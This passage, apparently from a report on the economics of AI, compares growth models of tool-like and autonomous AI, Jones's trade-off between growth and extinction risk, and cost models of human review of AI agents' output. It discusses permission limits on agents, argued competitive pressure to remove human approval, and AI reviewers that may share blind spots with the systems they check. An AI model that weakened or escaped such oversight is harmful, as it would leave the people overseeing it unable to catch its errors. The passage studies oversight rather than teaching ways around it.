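|---|---|---|
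| 0 | No change | 50% lower |
| 0.5 | 41% higher | 29% lower |
| 1 | 100% higher | No change |
| 1.5 | 183% higher | 41% higher |

The motor insurer's claims work has an elasticity of zero.

The formula assumes that the elasticity is constant and that sellers pass the whole saving on to customers. The price also halves only if labor is the only cost and wages stay the same. If labor is half the cost and the other costs don't change, doubling output per worker reduces the price by a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by 54 percent and employment falls by 23 percent. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.4. The formula is even less useful for the patent office, which doesn't automatically cut its fees when examiners get faster.

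Output per worker doubles whether the tool makes a worker twice as fast at everything or takes over the tasks that used to fill half her day. A farmer with fertilizer would also outperform a farmer without it on the kind of benchmark Kulveit and colleagues propose, even though fertilizer reduces the demand for farm labor.

Tadepalli's other example, taken from an essay by David Oks, is the bank teller. Cash machines automated part of the teller's job, but they increased the demand for bank branches and so helped teller employment. Teller employment fell when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and reduced the demand for branches. Tadepalli says the iPhone "certainly" meets Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of a pro-worker technology. That is debatable, because a customer who makes a transfer on her phone is using a machine to do what a teller used to do. The example is more convincing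 as a warning that a technology's effects on jobs are hard to predict, since the iPhone's designers could hardly have foreseen its effect on bank branches.

Design still matters more than Tadepalli allows. Higher demand can preserve jobs only if some of the work still needs people, so it wouldn't bring back the work that the cable-installing robot takes over from electricians. Employment is also a poor measure of the value of expertise, which is what Acemoglu and colleagues care about. Ride-hailing, for example, created many driving jobs but made knowing the streets less valuable.

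Tadepalli divides their nine policy proposals into those that try to change the technology, such as research grants and prizes, and those that change market incentives, such as tax reform and antitrust enforcement. He thinks the first kind can't work, because nobody can certify a tool as pro-worker without knowing how it will reorganize the economy. He considers the second kind coherent but describes it as redistribution, which overlooks that the tax proposal would also remove a bias toward machines. His case against grants and prizes is stronger, although a government that runs schools or a patent office can decide how many people work alongside the tools it pays for.

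### What designers and deployers control

An AI system's design can't guarantee that it will augment workers, because wages and employment also depend on things its designers don't control. Designers determine whether a person can see the system's intermediate steps, how long she waits for a response and whether she can redirect the work halfway through. Deployers decide who gets the tool, whether workers may ignore its advice, and whether the time it saves goes into better work or a smaller payroll. Neither group controls how much more customers will buy at a lower price, how many other people could do the job with the same tool, or what someone else will invent. These outside influences are also a problem for research that uses the text of patents to sort inventions into augmenting and automating ones.

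Designers and deployers also influence each other. In a paper described in ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026), Acemoglu argues that businesses plan around automation because they expect technology companies to offer nothing else, while technology companies develop automation because they expect businesses to keep asking for it. A large buyer that asked for collaborative tools could help break that cycle, even though it couldn't know how the tools would eventually affect wages.

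### Permissions don't depend on wages

Designers and deployers have much more control over an AI agent's safety than over its effect on wages. The damage an agent can do before anyone notices depends on which data it can reach, which tools it can use and which actions it can take without approval. Designers can build limits on all three into the system, and deployers can set them when they deploy it.

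The patent office has already set some rules of this kind. In April 2026 it did not yet allow ordinary patent examiners to use generative AI for official examination work, and was testing its internal system with supervisors first, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*. The office wanted examiners to make the final decisions, and it planned to restrict access to data and keep logs. MeriTalk's *AI is a ‘Supportive Assistant’ for Patent Examiners, Official Says* reports that in September the office's chief information officer described AI as a "supportive assistant" to the examiner. These rules and promises concern who does what, and the office could keep them with almost any number of examiners.

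The rules may soon matter more, because the USPTO is evaluating tools that draft its official responses to applicants, according to ExecutiveGov's *USPTO Appoints Jonathan Spencer as Chief AI Officer*. Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reports that an application now takes nearly two and a half years to reach a final decision, and that the acting commissioner for patents thinks giving examiners AI agents could cut this to one year.

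An agent that searched the prior art, wrote a decision and sent it to the applicant would be highly autonomous whether the patent office then dismissed half its examiners or hired more to handle appeals. Requiring an examiner to approve each decision would limit the agent's autonomy in either case.

Permissions can also change as evidence accumulates. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes expanding agents' autonomy gradually, with validation and human oversight. Developers can't enforce such a schedule alone, because a company that connects a model to its own software can add tools and remove approval steps. Customers also use the same model differently in a chat window and through a programming interface. But an auditor can check an agent's permissions before it starts work, whereas the agent's effect on wages may take years to appear.

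## Growth models of assistive and autonomous AI

Limits on what AI agents may do without approval reduce AI's economic value if its most valuable uses need agents that act alone. A firm can compare the wages it pays reviewers with the errors they catch. To study a whole economy over decades, economists use growth models, which calculate output from the number of workers, the stock of machines and the state of technology. In these models, people can invest part of that output in more machines.

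*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses such a model to estimate what an economy would give up by doing without autonomous AI. Sytsma, a researcher at the policy research organization RAND, wanted to put numbers on a dispute between the physicist Max Tegmark, who favors controllable tools, and the writer Gwern, who argues that agents inherently outperform them. In his main result, an economy with agents grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that uses AI only as a tool. He assumes that agents do every kind of work at least as well as people and can copy themselves, which makes them much more capable than today's agents.

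### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma calls the two economies Tool World and Agent World. In Tool World, output Y depends on capital K, technology A and the number of human workers L:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World adds N agents to the workforce, each of which does the work of ω people:

Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

If ω is 1, adding a thousand agents has the same effect as adding a thousand people. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought and how many agents each unit of hardware supports. Hardware gets 15 percent cheaper every year until it reaches 1 percent of its 2025 price. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help create more agents, so each unit of hardware supports more of them as computing gets cheaper.

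Research improves technology by producing new ideas at a rate of λ × R × a power of A, where R is research effort and λ is a constant set so that productivity growth starts at its recent pace of 0.9 percent a year. Sytsma chooses the exponent on A so that each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1 + ψ, where ψ is the boost they get from their tools. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers, with each AI counted as one to 20 people.

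| Assumption | Value or range | Sytsma's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of output (α) | 0.35 | Well established |
| Human population growth | 0.7% a year, falling to 0.5% | Well established |
| Boost from tools to a human researcher (ψ) | 10–90% | Limited |
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3–10% | Limited |
| Output of an agent relative to a worker (ω) | 1–10 | No direct evidence |
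| Research by an agent relative to a researcher | 1–20 | No direct evidence |
| Agents per unit of hardware | 0.00001–0.01 | No direct evidence |
| Year when agents can start to replicate | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |

Human population growth limits Tool World's growth by construction, so Sytsma himself finds it unsurprising that Agent World grows faster. His equations also leave out most of what assistive AI does, because tools help researchers find ideas but don't directly help anyone else. A claims handler who works twice as fast with an AI assistant adds no more to Tool World's output than one who works without it. If assistants made every worker 15 percent more productive by 2045, output would be about 9.5 percent higher under the production equation, even without extra investment. That would add nearly half a percentage point to annual growth, more than twice the entire benefit of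 AI in Tool World. Both worlds also leave out new kinds of goods and tasks, which are the main source of value in Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation.

### The simulations

Sytsma ran both economies from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, each time with a different random combination of the uncertain values.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
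| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The median gap in growth between Agent World and Tool World is 2.6 percentage points, well below the mean of 3.8. Sytsma puts Agent World's GDP in 2045 at 3.55 times Tool World's on average, which he rounds to 3.6. Elsewhere in the study, he gives this ratio as "three times" and "nearly four times".

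None of these figures can be calculated from the average growth rates alone. Growth of 5.8 percent a year for 20 years multiplies GDP by 3.09, and growth of 2 percent multiplies it by 1.49, so a steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World only about 2.1 times as rich. The average of 3.55 is higher because growth compounds, so a few runs with explosive growth can raise average GDP far more than they raise the average growth rate.

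Suppose the growth gap is 2.6 points in nine runs out of ten and 14.6 points in the tenth. The mean gap is then 3.8 points and the median 2.6, as in the study. Agent World ends up 1.65 times as rich as Tool World in the nine runs and 14.5 times as rich in the tenth, for an average of 2.9. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World is richer by several orders of magnitude. One run in a thousand with a ratio of 1,000 would alone add 1.0 to the average. He doesn't report how many such runs there were or the median GDP ratio, but his median growth rates imply that Agent World is about 65 percent richer in 2045 in a typical run.

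Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of the runs, but only by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents being inefficient and short of hardware. The research equation also contributes, because human researchers in Agent World lose the boost that tools give them in Tool World, and a few agents may not make up for it. A country that allowed agents could also keep its research tools, so these runs are not evidence that restricting AI could speed up growth.

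The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware supports, which is also one of the least certain numbers in the study. Sytsma's range for it spans a factor of 1,000, and he derived it from rough estimates of the human brain's computing power. Spending on hardware and the agents' skill at research also matter a great deal.

### How many of the researchers are AI

Sytsma also sorted the runs by the share of researchers who are agents. Where agents make up less than a quarter, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they make up 90 percent or more, the gap in annual growth is much larger by 2045, although he puts it at more than 15 percentage points in one passage, at least 25 in another and more than 30 in a third. He infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits, and that gradual strategies could leave a country far behind.

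This threshold comes partly from measuring AI agents as a share of all researchers. The share is 50 percent with one AI researcher per human researcher, 90 percent with nine, and 99 percent with 99, so the top group includes economies with nine AI researchers per human researcher and economies with thousands. The share also isn't an independent cause of growth. Runs with cheap and plentiful agents have a high share of AI researchers, but they also have a vast AI workforce producing goods and services. A country that replaced its scientists with expensive agents would raise the share without getting the same growth.

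Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without friction, and he sets no explicit limit on energy, so he calls the results an upper bound on the benefits. He also calculates how large the unmodeled advantages of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output through 2045. With future output discounted at 8 percent a year, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025, and the lower figure applies to a very risk-averse planner. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma considers the threshold through 2045 fairly low, given that the risks include human extinction.

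He also estimates that having agents begin to replicate one year earlier would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median run, with estimates ranging from 20 percent at the 5th percentile to 380 percent at the 95th. Companies and governments would have a strong reason to hurry even if they expected only part of that gain.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reaches a much smaller estimate by starting from tasks. It measures the gain in total factor productivity, meaning output growth that more labor or capital doesn't explain. To a first approximation, this gain is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects 5 percent of tasks and makes them 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75 percent. Even if those tasks became free, the gain would be only about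 5 percent.

*The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an unsigned synthesis of Acemoglu's publications, puts his upper limit on the productivity gain at 0.53 to 0.66 percent. If that gain came from 5 percent of tasks, it would imply an average cost saving of 11 to 13 percent on those tasks. GDP can rise by more than productivity because better technology also attracts investment.

Acemoglu explained the 5 percent in a July 2026 essay for *The Humanist Review of AI*, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He had expected AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks by the end of the 2020s, which he estimated made up about 20 percent of the work in the US economy. Because electricity, computers and computer vision had spread slowly, he assumed that firms would automate only a quarter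 of that work, or 5 percent of the total, within ten years. He predicted that this would raise GDP by about 1.5 percent over the decade.

In the essay he concedes that AI models have since improved much faster than he and many others expected. He still doubts that they will transform production quickly, because he sees few applications that firms can easily adopt. He gives the example of speech recognition software, which by his account is only slightly better on personal computers today than it was in 2000. Dragon NaturallySpeaking already transcribed his dictation with about 95 percent accuracy in 1997. The company that made it changed hands several times, and its later owners turned to medical and business customers. Fortune (2026) also described him in June as skeptical of AI's economic upside.

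Sytsma notes that Tool World's extra growth of 0.2 percentage points a year is close to Acemoglu's estimate, which he gives as 0.10 to 0.16. The two numbers measure different things, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Acemoglu's 5 percent consists of work that AI takes over from people, which cannot happen in Tool World. Sytsma's 0.2 points come from people doing research with better tools. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a forecast of how little automation will happen in ten years, not a measure of how much assistive AI is worth.

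His formula can also produce large numbers. If AI automated half of all tasks and halved their cost, the formula would give a gain of 25 percent, or about 2.3 percentage points of growth a year for a decade. The approximation is less accurate for such large changes, but the result is close to Sytsma's median gap. Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI can do and how soon firms will use it for them.

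In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) object that adding up savings task by task stops working once AI speeds up research, because better technology then produces still better technology. They think it also fails once machines can do all cognitive work.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work, which explains why the models diverge. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise it becomes ever more expensive. His likely examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, perhaps arts and crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. As long as people have to do even one kind of bottleneck work, the supply of people limits growth, no matter how cheap the other tasks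 become. Once computers can do all of it, another data center adds to output much as another million workers would, and the economy can grow as fast as its computing power. People may still do supplementary work without slowing growth. Bottleneck work always requires people in Tool World but never in Agent World, so the two models are certain to diverge eventually, and the calibration mainly determines when.

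In Restrepo's model, wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace a worker, so labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing power grows. If labor and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages are no lower than before AI, because people could keep producing among themselves as they did before. Total wages could fall if workers also compete with machines for land or energy. Even without that competition, some workers lose while others gain.

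### Jones's dilemma with a second path

Sytsma leaves the danger of autonomous AI out of his equations. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in an American Economic Association journal in 2024) models growth and extinction risk together. While advanced AI is in use, consumption per person grows at an annual rate g, and humanity faces an annual extinction risk d. After T years, consumption per person has risen by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−dT).

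In the version with logarithmic utility, being alive is worth u0 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's, and being dead is worth zero. Jones sets u0 at 6 because a year of life in the United States is worth roughly $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Expected utility after T years of AI use is therefore:

e^(−dT) × (u0 + gT)

After T years of AI, people have utility u0 + gT. Another year adds g, but with probability d it destroys everything they have. Continuing is worthwhile as long as g is greater than d × (u0 + gT), so people should stop when their utility reaches g/d.

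If AI produces growth of 10 percent a year at an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, g/d is 10. Utility starts at 6 and reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. At an annual risk of 2 percent, g/d is only 5, so it is best not to start. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is.

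The answer also changes if extra consumption loses its value more quickly as people get richer. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2 (logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1), people should stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a total extinction risk of 4 percent. In a more detailed version of the model, where consumption grows 2 percent a year without AI and the extinction risk comes all at once, a society with the same coefficient would accept at most a 4.9 percent risk in exchange for 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit at 10 percent growth would rise to 29 percent, because longer lives are worth more to people who are already rich.

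In Jones's model, a single technology brings both growth (g) and risk (d), and people choose only whether to use it and for how long. They can't choose a kind of AI with less growth and much less risk, which is what advocates of tool AI propose. The model also ties medical gains to the same technology. If assistive AI could find the same cures, they would be a reason to prefer it rather than to accept more danger.

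Adding a second path to the simple model shows how much this matters, though the path and its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose tools produce 3 percent growth at an annual extinction risk of 0.1 percent, while agents produce 10 percent at 1 percent. After 40 years, expected utility is higher with tools (6.92) than with agents (6.70), even though 40 years is the best stopping time for the agent path. Consumption on the tool path is only 3.3 times today's, but the probability of survival is 96 percent, compared with 67 percent on the agent path.

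The result is easy to reverse:

| Change to the example | Agent path | Tool path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.70 | 6.92 |
| Agents' annual risk is 0.5% | 8.19 | 6.92 |
| Tools produce 2% growth | 6.70 | 6.53 |
| Tools' annual risk is 0.3% | 6.70 | 6.39 |
| People use AI for 20 years | 6.55 | 6.47 |
| Risk aversion coefficient is 2 | 4.68 | 6.44 |

With everything else unchanged, agents are the better choice if tools produce less than 2.44 percent growth, if the agents' annual risk is below 0.92 percent, or if people use AI for less than 28 years. These margins are narrow compared with the uncertainty about the risks. Only the change in the last row strengthens the case for tools. A society with that attitude to risk would be worse off after 40 years on the agent path than if it had never used AI, and it would do better to stop early.

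Under the same formula, with Sytsma's mean growth rates less population growth of about 0.6 percent a year, the gain from 20 years of Agent World would justify a total extinction risk of up to about 10 percent with logarithmic utility and about 6 percent with a coefficient of 2. This assumes that Tool World carries no risk and that the gains in consumption last. Above those limits, Tool World would be the better choice even though its economy is much smaller. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that, with realistic risk aversion, a benevolent planner may prefer to do without AI that outperforms people at everything if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero.

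### Agents under supervision

Both models leave out agents that work under human supervision. Sytsma expects the real economy to contain a mix of tools and agents, but he compares only the extremes. Agent World differs from Tool World because machines can substitute for people and their number has no limit, neither of which is the same as working unsupervised.

In the insurer example, one person could approve the work of agents that had replaced 20 handlers. If everyone in the economy supervised 20 agents and each agent did the work of one person, the effective workforce would be 20 times as large. With the same capital and technology, Sytsma's production equation would then give seven times as much output, about double his average gap for 2045. The typical gap of 65 percent would require two or three supervised agents per person. These figures are estimates of what supervision would permit,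 not forecasts, because most work is harder to check than a claims file and the hardware would still have to be built.

Supervision would still limit growth in the long run. If people had to approve every decision, approval would become a bottleneck, and output could grow only as fast as the number of people or their checking speed grew. This would prevent the explosive runs that raise Sytsma's average, but not necessarily the gains in his typical run.

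Growiec and Prettner doubt that such a rule would last. They expect competition to push firms to stop relying on human decisions that are orders of magnitude slower than a machine's, and they argue that keeping people in the loop would severely restrict growth. How soon growth would be restricted depends on how many agents one person can supervise without missing serious errors, and none of these growth models estimates that number.

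## Models of when human checking pays for itself

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long each check takes and how often a check finds a failure that someone has to fix.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI system does it at almost no cost and gets it right 70 percent of the time. A reviewer spends 10 minutes on each result and catches 80 percent of the failures, and someone redoes those by hand. Out of 100 tasks, 30 fail, and the reviewer catches 24 of them. The reviews take 1,000 minutes and the redone tasks take 1,440, so each task needs 24.4 minutes of human time on average. The work goes about 2.5 times as fast as before, and 6 percent of the results are wrong.

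Better AI reduces the time spent on repairs, but people still have to review every result. At 10 minutes per review, they could work at most six times as fast, even if every result were correct. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI in regulated firms, treats the ratio of checking cost to production cost as decisive. Using AI to extract data from documents is worthwhile even if a person checks every field. Using it for judgment-heavy work is not, because checking a judgment costs nearly as much as making it. In the example with 10-minute reviews, delegation would stop saving time if each review took longer than 45.6 minutes.

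### What an error has to cost

At 70 percent reliability, the reviewer spends about 42 minutes reading per failure caught, and the repair takes another 60. Review therefore pays if an undetected error costs more than about $102. At 99 percent reliability, the reviewer catches one failure per 125 results, which take 1,250 minutes to read, so review pays only if an undetected error costs more than about $1,310. In general, if the AI is right with probability p and the reviewer catches a share c of the failures, review pays when an undetected error costs more than 60 + 10 ÷ ((1 − p) × c) dollars.

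Checking also stops paying for itself when errors are expensive enough, because some get past the reviewer and doing the task by hand becomes cheaper. The last column below assumes that people working by hand make no mistakes.

| AI reliability | Failures caught | Human time per task | Wrong results | Review pays above | Work by hand is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 24.4 min | 6% | $102 | $593 |
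| 70% | 50% | 19.0 min | 15% | $127 | $273 |
| 90% | 80% | 14.8 min | 2% | $185 | $2,260 |
| 90% | 50% | 13.0 min | 5% | $260 | $940 |
| 99% | 80% | 10.5 min | 0.2% | $1,310 | $24,760 |
| 99% | 50% | 10.3 min | 0.5% | $2,060 | $9,940 |

As a reviewer becomes less careful, the range of stakes in which review is the best choice shrinks from both ends. At 70 percent reliability, the range disappears if the reviewer catches less than about 24 percent of failures. A firm that measured only hours saved would count less careful review as an improvement, because the process looks faster when nobody spends time repairing unnoticed failures.

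Reviewing low-stakes, high-volume work is mostly a waste of money. If an error costs $10 and a firm has 10,000 such tasks, full review at 70 percent reliability costs $244,000 in reading and repairs and prevents $24,000 worth of errors. Firms will leave such work unsupervised unless a rule requires review.

If an error costs $50,000, the choice depends on how good people are at the task. When the AI is 99 percent reliable, the expected cost per task is $500 for unreviewed AI, about $110 for reviewed AI and $60 for a person who never errs. But if people working by hand also get 1 percent of tasks wrong, manual work costs $560 and reviewed AI about $114.

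Both calculations assume that whoever decides how much to check also bears the losses from errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar cost structure but lets the worker choose how much effort to put into checking. An employee who spends 10 minutes on each review and loses nothing by missing an error has little reason to check as carefully as the employer would like.

A reviewer's time can also be worth more than the wage. In *Queue & AI* (2026), drafts wait for scarce reviewers, and every minute spent on one draft delays the others, so it is best to let low-risk drafts through unread. If these delays tripled the cost of a reviewer's minute, every dollar threshold in the table would triple too.

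### Checking only the doubtful results

The sixfold limit applies only if a person reviews everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for deciding which fields in a document to review. Reviewing a field is worthwhile if its probability of being correct is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, k is the cost of the review and L is the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs 50 cents and leaves a 1 percent chance of error. If an error costs $50, a person should check every field that is less than 98 percent likely to be correct. If an error costs $5, the cutoff falls to 89 percent.

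Selective review can save far more time than full review. Suppose the AI in the worked example is 99 percent reliable and marks 5 percent of its results as doubtful, and that these include 80 percent of its failures. If the reviewer reads only the marked results, human time falls to 0.9 minutes per task. The work is then 68 times as fast as doing it by hand, compared with 5.7 times under full review, but the share of wrong results rises from 0.2 to 0.36 percent.

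These gains depend on the AI flagging the results that are more likely to be wrong. If it flagged results at random, 0.96 percent of results would be wrong, hardly better than with no review. *The Checking Problem* therefore advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can identify its own errors, which few pilot projects report. Running the same input three times and checking that cited passages exist are two cheap tests of a system's output.

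### The price of accuracy

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate to make their AI. Higher accuracy saves more labor but costs more to develop, and each firm picks the level that minimizes its total cost. Under partial automation, the AI does some of the work and a person finishes it. For example, the AI might narrow a diagnosis to a short list from which a radiologist chooses.

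Li and colleagues convert accuracy into labor savings using entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains about the right answer. They assume a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty she has to resolve. If AI resolves 80 percent of the uncertainty a worker used to resolve, it saves 80 percent of her time on that part of the task. Full automation means the AI matches workers' usual error rate on its own.

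To estimate the resources needed for greater accuracy, they trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations, with 50 runs of each. Performance improved with more data, more training and larger models, but with diminishing returns. When the task was to tell two kinds of image apart, a small system saved 80 percent of the labor. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large saved 91 percent. Training computation depends on model size multiplied by the number of steps, so the larger system needed 100 times as much computation to save another 11 percentage points. With 500 kinds of image, the same expansion raised the savings from 35 to 75 percent.

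Li and colleagues then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy. They measured the results as shares of the pay for work that computer vision could technically do, not as shares of tasks.

| Who shares one AI system | Partial automation | Full automation | Not worth automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

They conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome. Their results for single firms support this, but their results for the whole economy suggest the opposite. The cost of developing an accurate system is largely fixed, so it becomes affordable once many customers share it. AI companies already sell the same general models to customers in every industry, although some tasks still need a firm's own data. Even partial automation may leave people little to do, since the partly automated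 tasks are on average 93 percent automated when firms in the same industry group share systems.

The estimates cover less than 4 percent of US labor compensation. Li and colleagues expect the same logic to hold for language models but didn't test it. Their model also has no separate cost of checking. It assumes a person picks up exactly where the AI stops, without spending time finding out whether its work is right. Adding that cost would make partial automation less attractive.

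### Workers, solvers and AI that can only advise

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models how firms reorganize around AI. People in the model differ in the share of problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers, who work on problems and ask for help when they get stuck, and the more knowledgeable become solvers, who answer their questions.

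Suppose five workers can each solve 60 percent of problems, an expert can solve 95 percent, and the expert answers a question in half the time a worker spends on a job. For every five jobs, the workers bring the expert two questions, which take up all the expert's time. The team completes an average of 4.75 jobs. If all six worked alone, they would complete 3.95.

Autonomous AI can work alone, work under supervision, or answer questions. If it solves 80 percent of problems, 10 AI workers complete eight jobs on their own and 9.5 with the same expert supervising them. The expert therefore adds 1.5 jobs and can earn the value of those jobs, well above the 0.95 she would produce by herself.

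Non-autonomous AI can only answer questions. A worker who solves 20 percent of problems unaided can solve 80 percent with its advice. Because the AI can't do jobs itself, some computing power sits idle, so its advice is free and the worker earns the full 0.8 she produces. If the AI could also work alone, its owner would charge for the time it spent advising her, and she would earn 0.48 with the same advice.

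| Type of AI | Least knowledgeable people | Most knowledgeable people | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with workers' knowledge | May lose or gain | Gain | Higher than with advice only |
| Autonomous, with solvers' knowledge | Gain | Gain | Higher than with advice only |
| Advice only | Gain most, if the AI is good enough to use | May lose or gain, but earn less than with autonomous AI | Lower than with autonomous AI |

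People whose knowledge matches that of autonomous AI always lose, because the AI is an exact substitute for them. This somewhat supports the idea that the benefits of assistive AI are better shared, though people who used to answer questions also lose when AI only gives advice.

Ide and Talamàs's result on output follows largely from their assumptions. They assume that computing power and job opportunities are both abundant, so AI that can work alone puts otherwise idle computers to use. More computing power widens the gap in output, but they leave its size to later research. They also assume that agents know when they can't solve a problem and ask for help, whereas the costly failures in the worked example are those that look like successes.

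The model also ranks people and AI on a single scale, so an expert can solve everything the AI can and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) lets them have different strengths. In that case, AI that refers problems to a person creates value only if she is better at those problems than at problems picked at random. A supervisor with the same weaknesses as the AI may add little, even if she is very knowledgeable.

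### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheaper, the ability to verify it becomes the scarce input, because more computing power and data keep lowering the cost of automating a task while verification depends on human time and experience. A task is safe to delegate if AI does it for less than a person's wage and checking the result costs less than the most anyone would pay for the check. Catalini and colleagues place tasks that meet only the first condition in the "Runaway Risk Zone."

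In the model, verification costs w × t ÷ S, where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until a mistake becomes apparent and S is the reviewer's experience. A compiler reveals some programming errors within milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. Such delays are a serious problem for the worked example, because a 10-minute review can catch 80 percent of failures only if those failures become apparent within 10 minutes.

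Experts check work faster but may still cost more per check. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, a reviewer with four times the experience earns eight times as much per hour and needs a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because AI takes over the junior work in which people used to gain experience and because reviewers' corrections become training data that helps automate their own jobs.

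Firms may also check too little because other people bear part of the damage. Suppose an error by a 99 percent reliable system costs $5,000, but the firm pays only $1,000 of it. The firm will skip the review because its loss is below the break-even point of $1,310, even though the review would be worthwhile for society. Catalini and colleagues favor stricter liability and mandatory insurance, which would make these firms willing to pay for more checking.

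Their model goes too far in counting unverified AI work as adding nothing to productive capacity. In the example, unreviewed work is valuable even at 70 percent reliability when each error costs $10. Some difficult work is also easy to check, as they acknowledge for mathematical proofs and protein structures. Their argument is strongest where errors are expensive and take a long time to appear, but they do not estimate how much of the economy fits that description.

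### AI that checks AI

AI can do part of the checking. If it pointed the reviewer to the doubtful passages and cut a review from 10 minutes to three, the maximum speed-up would rise from sixfold to 20-fold, provided the reviewer still caught as many failures.

Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. If an AI is 70 percent reliable and one check catches 80 percent of its failures, 6 percent of results are still wrong. A second check that also catches 80 percent would reduce this to 1.2 percent if the two checks were independent, but it would make no difference if both missed the same failures. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap is large but don't measure it.

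*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on drafts written by AI. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5 percent. In almost every review, the reviewer checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two near that rate. It corrected the mistake in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, so the misses came from not looking, which better instructions might fix. But figures are easy to check, so the test provides little evidence about blind spots in matters of judgment.

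Checking can also cost more than a better first draft. In the same study, using a cheaper model for the draft and then reviewing it cost 2.2 times as much as using the stronger model alone and took 3.2 times as long. No errors got through with either method in 20 sets of documents.

Ordinary human review, combined with AI flags, can catch some of the errors the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance program. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target using the flags alone, and 25 met it when people also reviewed unflagged cases. The AI had no way to detect some other kinds of error, so even perfect flagging would have missed them.

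### How much value supervision keeps

An AI system that never failed and needed no review would save the whole $60 in the worked example. With full review, the share of that saving that remains is:

1 − t/T − (1 − p) × (c + (1 − c) × L/T)

Here t is the review time, T is the time the task takes by hand, and L is the cost of an undetected error. The table shows the net saving per task compared with flawless work by hand, assuming that time is worth $1 a minute and the reviewer catches 80 percent of failures.

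| Cost of an error | 70% reliable, reviewed | 70% reliable, unreviewed | 99% reliable, reviewed | 99% reliable, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $35 | $57 | $50 | $60 |
| $200 | $24 | $0 | $49 | $58 |
| $1,000 | −$24 | −$240 | $48 | $50 |
| $10,000 | −$564 | −$2,940 | $30 | −$40 |

When errors cost $10, full review keeps about 61 percent of the savings from unsupervised use at 70 percent reliability, and 83 percent at 99 percent. As reliability approaches 100 percent, the share approaches 1 − t/T, or five-sixths. That limit would be 97 percent if a review took two minutes and 50 percent if it took 30. When errors are expensive, AI can be worth using only with supervision, as in the last row at 99 percent reliability.

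These shares apply to a fixed amount of work. When reviews are quick, requiring a person to approve every result would add little to the cost of that work. But if a firm could sell far more at a lower price, the requirement would cost it much more in lost growth, because each reviewer could approve at most six results an hour no matter how many agents were running.

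## Experiments on people working with AI assistance

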